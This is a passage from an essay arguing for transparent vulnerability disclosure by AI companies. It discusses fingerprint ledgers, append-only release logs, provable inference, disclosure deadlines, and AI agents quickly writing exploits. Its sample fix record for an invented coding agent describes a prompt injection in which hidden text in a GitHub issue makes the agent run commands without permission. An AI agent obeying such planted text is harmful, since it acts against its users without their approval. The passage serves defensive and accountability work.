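1. Anthropic writes up the finding in a fixed layout, including the project, the location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far.
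2. It runs the document through SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of 128 characters.
3. It publishes the fingerprint and keeps the document private while the software's maintainers work on a fix.
4. It publishes the document when the waiting period ends.
5. Anyone can run the formula on the document and check that the result matches the fingerprint.

The layout must be fixed because one extra space would change the fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same fingerprint, so Anthropic can't soften a description afterwards without causing a mismatch.

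On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard listed 7,349 fingerprints, all for flaws in open-source projects. Anthropic promises never to remove a fingerprint. If it withdraws a finding, the fingerprint stays on the list with a note.

The fingerprints are weaker evidence about timing. Anthropic takes the commitment dates from its own records, and a date can be earlier than the day the company calculated or first listed the fingerprint. An outsider can only be sure that the fingerprint existed by the day someone saved a copy of the page. Anthropic could solve this by sending each day's list to an independent timestamping service.

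If Anthropic kept such a ledger for Claude Code, it could prove when its staff found the host-name flaw, a date it has not disclosed. With a timestamped fingerprint, Anthropic could have published the original document in May and shown how long the repair took. The document would also contain the severity staff first assigned, so readers could see whether the company lowered it before publication. A growing number of old, unopened fingerprints would suggest that the company was leaving findings unpublished.

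The ledger shows only the flaws that staff enter. A company could leave out the most embarrassing ones, and every fingerprint would still match its document.

Outside reports can partly test whether a company's ledger is complete. A rule could require the company to point to an earlier fingerprint in the ledger whenever it closes a report as a duplicate of something its staff had already found. If it can do so for 18 of 20 such reports, the ledger probably includes most of what its staff find, at least among the kinds of flaws that outsiders also look for. If it can do so for only five, either the ledger has large gaps or many of the reports weren't duplicates. For flaws that outsiders rarely find, an auditor would have to compare the ledger with the company's internal list of fixes.

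### Append-only logs of released software

Apple has a way to make omissions much harder. Its Private Cloud Compute system, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records every version of the server software in a public log. An iPhone sends data only after the server proves, with the help of a security chip, that it is running a version in the log. If Apple left a version out, iPhones would not send data to servers running it.

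Logs of this kind usually combine hashes in a tree:

1. The operator calculates a hash of each release.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. The root depends on every entry.
3. It signs the root and publishes it.
4. When it adds a release, it publishes a new root and a few intermediate hashes, which prove that the new tree still contains the old one.

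An operator who changed or deleted an old entry couldn't produce a valid proof linking the old root to the new one. Proving that a release is in a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so observers have to compare the roots they receive.

Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it. Researchers can then compare two versions of a server program, which is normally impossible. They still have to work out which changes were safety fixes, since the log only proves that a version existed. A log like this would have kept a permanent entry for Claude Code version 2.1.88 after Anthropic withdrew it.

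### Could hosted models have the same kind of log?

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a possible extension to models. The company and its academic partners built FlashProve, a program that proves mathematically that a particular model produced a particular reply. Users don't have to trust the provider's hardware, and the proof reveals nothing about the model's weights.

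With FlashProve, the provider first publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. For each reply, the provider can produce a proof that it came from the committed model. A proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads checks it in about 17 seconds.

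If a company put each new commitment in an append-only log, outsiders could see when it changed a model and confirm that a retest had used the new version. With such a log, OpenAI could have proved that the GPT-4o rollback restored the earlier model by generating proofs against that model's commitment. The hourly log-probability tests could only have suggested that something had changed.

The proof doesn't show whether the new weights are safer than the old ones. It also doesn't cover filters outside the model, and the company would have to disclose or commit to its system prompt separately. X's fix for Grok could have consisted entirely of such outside measures.

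FlashProve is also still a prototype. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that each request is limited to 1,024 tokens, which is far too short to reproduce a failure that appears after an hour of conversation. The developers used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but according to Pogorelec, they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match.

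Proving a reply takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as generating it normally. That rules out proving every reply but still allows audits. At the reported speed of 110 tokens per second, proving 300 test conversations of the maximum length would take one GPU about 47 minutes.

Random checks would be practical too, because FlashProve can produce its proofs after the model has replied. Proving one request in a thousand would add 7–9% to the computing required. If a provider secretly used a different model for 1% of requests, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it, as long as someone other than the provider chose which replies to check.

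### Do public notices help attackers?

They can, and AI has made the danger greater. But the evidence supports briefly delaying disclosure while users receive the fix, and gives much less support to never disclosing.

In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, repaired a flaw in cohttp, a library that handles web traffic for programs in the OCaml language. A server using the library was supposed to share files from only one folder. vuln.today's *Cohttp* explains that the library removed the ".." parts of an address, which lead out of the folder, before decoding it. An attacker could therefore hide these parts by writing the slash as "%2f" and read other files.

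Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, gives this account of what happened:

1. A private report arrived through the trading firm Jane Street. Someone had found the flaw with Claude Fable.
2. Madhavapeddy's own AI agent, given a rough idea of the problem, produced a working attack in under a minute.
3. He quietly opened a public request for other developers to review the repair.
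4. About ten minutes later, his web server began receiving requests with the same kind of disguised address.
5. He released the repaired version, 6.3.0, on 22 August.

The probes therefore came before users could install the fix. vuln.today listed the CVE record a week after the release.

Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were monitoring public code for fixes. This is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Bassill's *Path-based attacks against web servers* describes such probes, including ones with "..%2f", as old and "still everywhere". The server's logs from the previous weeks would help show whether the probes were new. The attack Madhavapeddy's agent wrote is better evidence of the danger, because it shows how little information an attacker needs.

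The case is often a poor argument for fixing flaws silently, because the first public clue was the repair itself, not an advisory. A silent fix in open-source code leaves that clue for attackers and gives users no warning. Anthropic took the same risk with the host-name flaw. It would have been safer to prepare the repair privately, then publish the code, the release and a short notice together.

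Other evidence does support caution about disclosing details. Madhavapeddy cites a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, that attackers tried to exploit nine hours after the advisory appeared, although nobody had published a working attack. In an older experiment he cites, an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 flaws when given their CVE descriptions and 7% without them. But he also reports that exploitation now begins an average of seven days before a patch exists, so attackers often already know about the flaw.

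Secrecy has also become harder to maintain. Stanley, who coordinates security reports for large open-source projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that the flood of reports was causing more accidental leaks, and that making reports public immediately would let more people help with repairs. His colleagues replied that AI services were slow and expensive, so an attacker couldn't necessarily find the same flaw easily. Stanley decided to keep reports secret only when necessary.

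OpenAI's plan for critical flaws in widely used software is a reasonable compromise. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a repair.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early access.
3. Governments join the response.
4. More distributors and operators receive the details.
5. After the patch ships, the responders publish guidance.

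OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", but its plan ends with publication. Few AI products need all five stages, because companies such as Anthropic can update most installed copies automatically.

The case for not disclosing a fix is weakest when the fix is complete and server-side, because attackers can no longer reach the old version. It is stronger when the fix is partial, as it was with ShadowLeak. For behavioural fixes, a company can publish the failure rates and a fingerprint of the test prompts, then release the prompts later or show them to an auditor.

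### Would there be too many notices?

Readers could easily miss an important notice among hundreds of minor ones. Machine-readable advisories solve much of this problem for companies, because a program can show only those for the products and versions they use. Individual users mostly need to know whether to update, replace a password or check their files, so a notice should begin with that.

Writing the records is a more serious problem for volunteers than for AI companies. Stanley's teams were already struggling to handle the reports they received. AI companies have more staff and can use their own models to draft records. The CVE Program encourages this in its trial by suggesting questions for participants to ask a model, such as whether anyone is likely to use the product in a way that exposes the flaw. A person should still check the drafts.

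### Would honest companies look worse?

Disclosing more flaws will probably make a company look worse at first, because readers may take a longer list of advisories as a sign of a less safe product, as with the CVE counts for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's ledger doesn't show whether a company will accept that harm to its reputation, because it lists only flaws in other people's software.

A rule that applied to all companies would remove much of the disadvantage of disclosing fixes, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose one for many products from December 2027. Large customers could act sooner by requiring the same fix records from every supplier. Companies could also report how many of their safety fixes they have published, such as 36 out of 40. This would give readers a reason to prefer the company with the longer list, provided that an auditor had checked the total.

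### Deadlines for others and for themselves

In November 2026 Anthropic shortened the time that other organisations have before it publishes flaws in their software. The new limits apply to reports it sends from 1 January 2027. They are much more specific than what Anthropic and OpenAI promise for their own products:

| | Anthropic, for other people's software | Anthropic, for its own products | OpenAI, for its own products |
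|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaw | Publishes 30 days after its report | No known deadline; finders wait for written confirmation | Agrees a timeline with the finder once a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place |
| Other flaw | Publishes after 45 days | The same | The same |
| Flaw under attack | Publishes after 7 days | No known deadline | No known deadline |
| Full technical details | 30 days after a patch is available | No known deadline | No known deadline |

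Anthropic's reason for the change is that AI models now often rediscover each other's findings, so a flaw is unlikely to stay private for 90 days. That reasoning applies equally to flaws in Claude Code. Disclosure deadlines for other people's software also put pressure on maintainers who might otherwise do nothing. A company doesn't need an outside threat to repair its own product, so the useful deadline for its own flaws starts when the fix is available.

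Anthropic's existing policy is to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details of a flaw in someone else's software. Anthropic and Guan both say that users could install the fix for the host-name flaw by 1 April 2026. If applied to its own software, the same rule would have required Anthropic to publish the details by 16 May, four days before Guan did. The new 30-day rule would have set the deadline at 1 May.

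OpenAI is more consistent in this respect, but only because it is flexible with everyone. Its policy for flaws in other people's software also has no fixed deadline by default (OpenAI, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025). Outsiders sometimes set OpenAI a deadline. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports flaws, gave it 120 days to deal with a serious flaw reported in February 2026 (vuln.today, *ZDI-CAN-29475*, 2026).

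A published deadline also needs someone to enforce it. Anthropic is withholding details of some serious flaws in other people's software that have passed its 90-day limit, and it has given the maintainers 30 more days. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that these flaws have outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new 30-day one. Anthropic itself disclosed the delay. For flaws in Anthropic's own products, an outside coordinator could hold the finding and publish it on the agreed date.

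### A minimal fix record

The example below is for a flaw in Tern, an invented coding agent. Text hidden in a GitHub issue could make Tern run a command without asking the user. The company fixed the permission check and retrained the model to ignore such text.

The two repairs need different tests. The permission check gives the same result every time, so 20 attempts are plenty. The model's answers vary, so the company ran 400 attempts before and after the change. It published a short notice with the fix on 11 March and added the technical details 30 days later.

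| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and revisions | TERN-2027-014, published 11 March 2027; technical details added 10 April |
| Flaw | Hidden text in an issue could make Tern run a command without permission |
| What users should do | Update, and replace any passwords that Tern could read while working on public issues |
| Discovery | Company staff, 4 March; independently timestamped fingerprint published 5 March |
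| Affected versions | 3.1.0 to 3.4.1; staff tested every release |
| Fixed version | 3.4.2, released 11 March; file hash published and old versions archived |
| Hosted version | Exposed from 2 February to 9 March |
| Severity | 8.8 under CVSS 3.1, assuming that the attacker needs no privileges, the user has to open the issue, and the attacker could read, change or delete anything Tern can reach |
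| Known attacks | None in the hosted version's logs; unknown for installed copies |
| Test of the permission check | Attack worked in 20 of 20 attempts on 3.4.1 and 0 of 20 on 3.4.2 |
| Test of the model | Followed the hidden text in 46 of 400 attempts before retraining (11.5%) and 3 of 400 after (0.75%) |
| Remaining risk | The model still sometimes follows hidden text; Tern should now ask before running the command |
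| Related records | One CVE ID, one changelog line labelled "Security", one VEX file |
| Disputes | Name and address of an outside coordinator |
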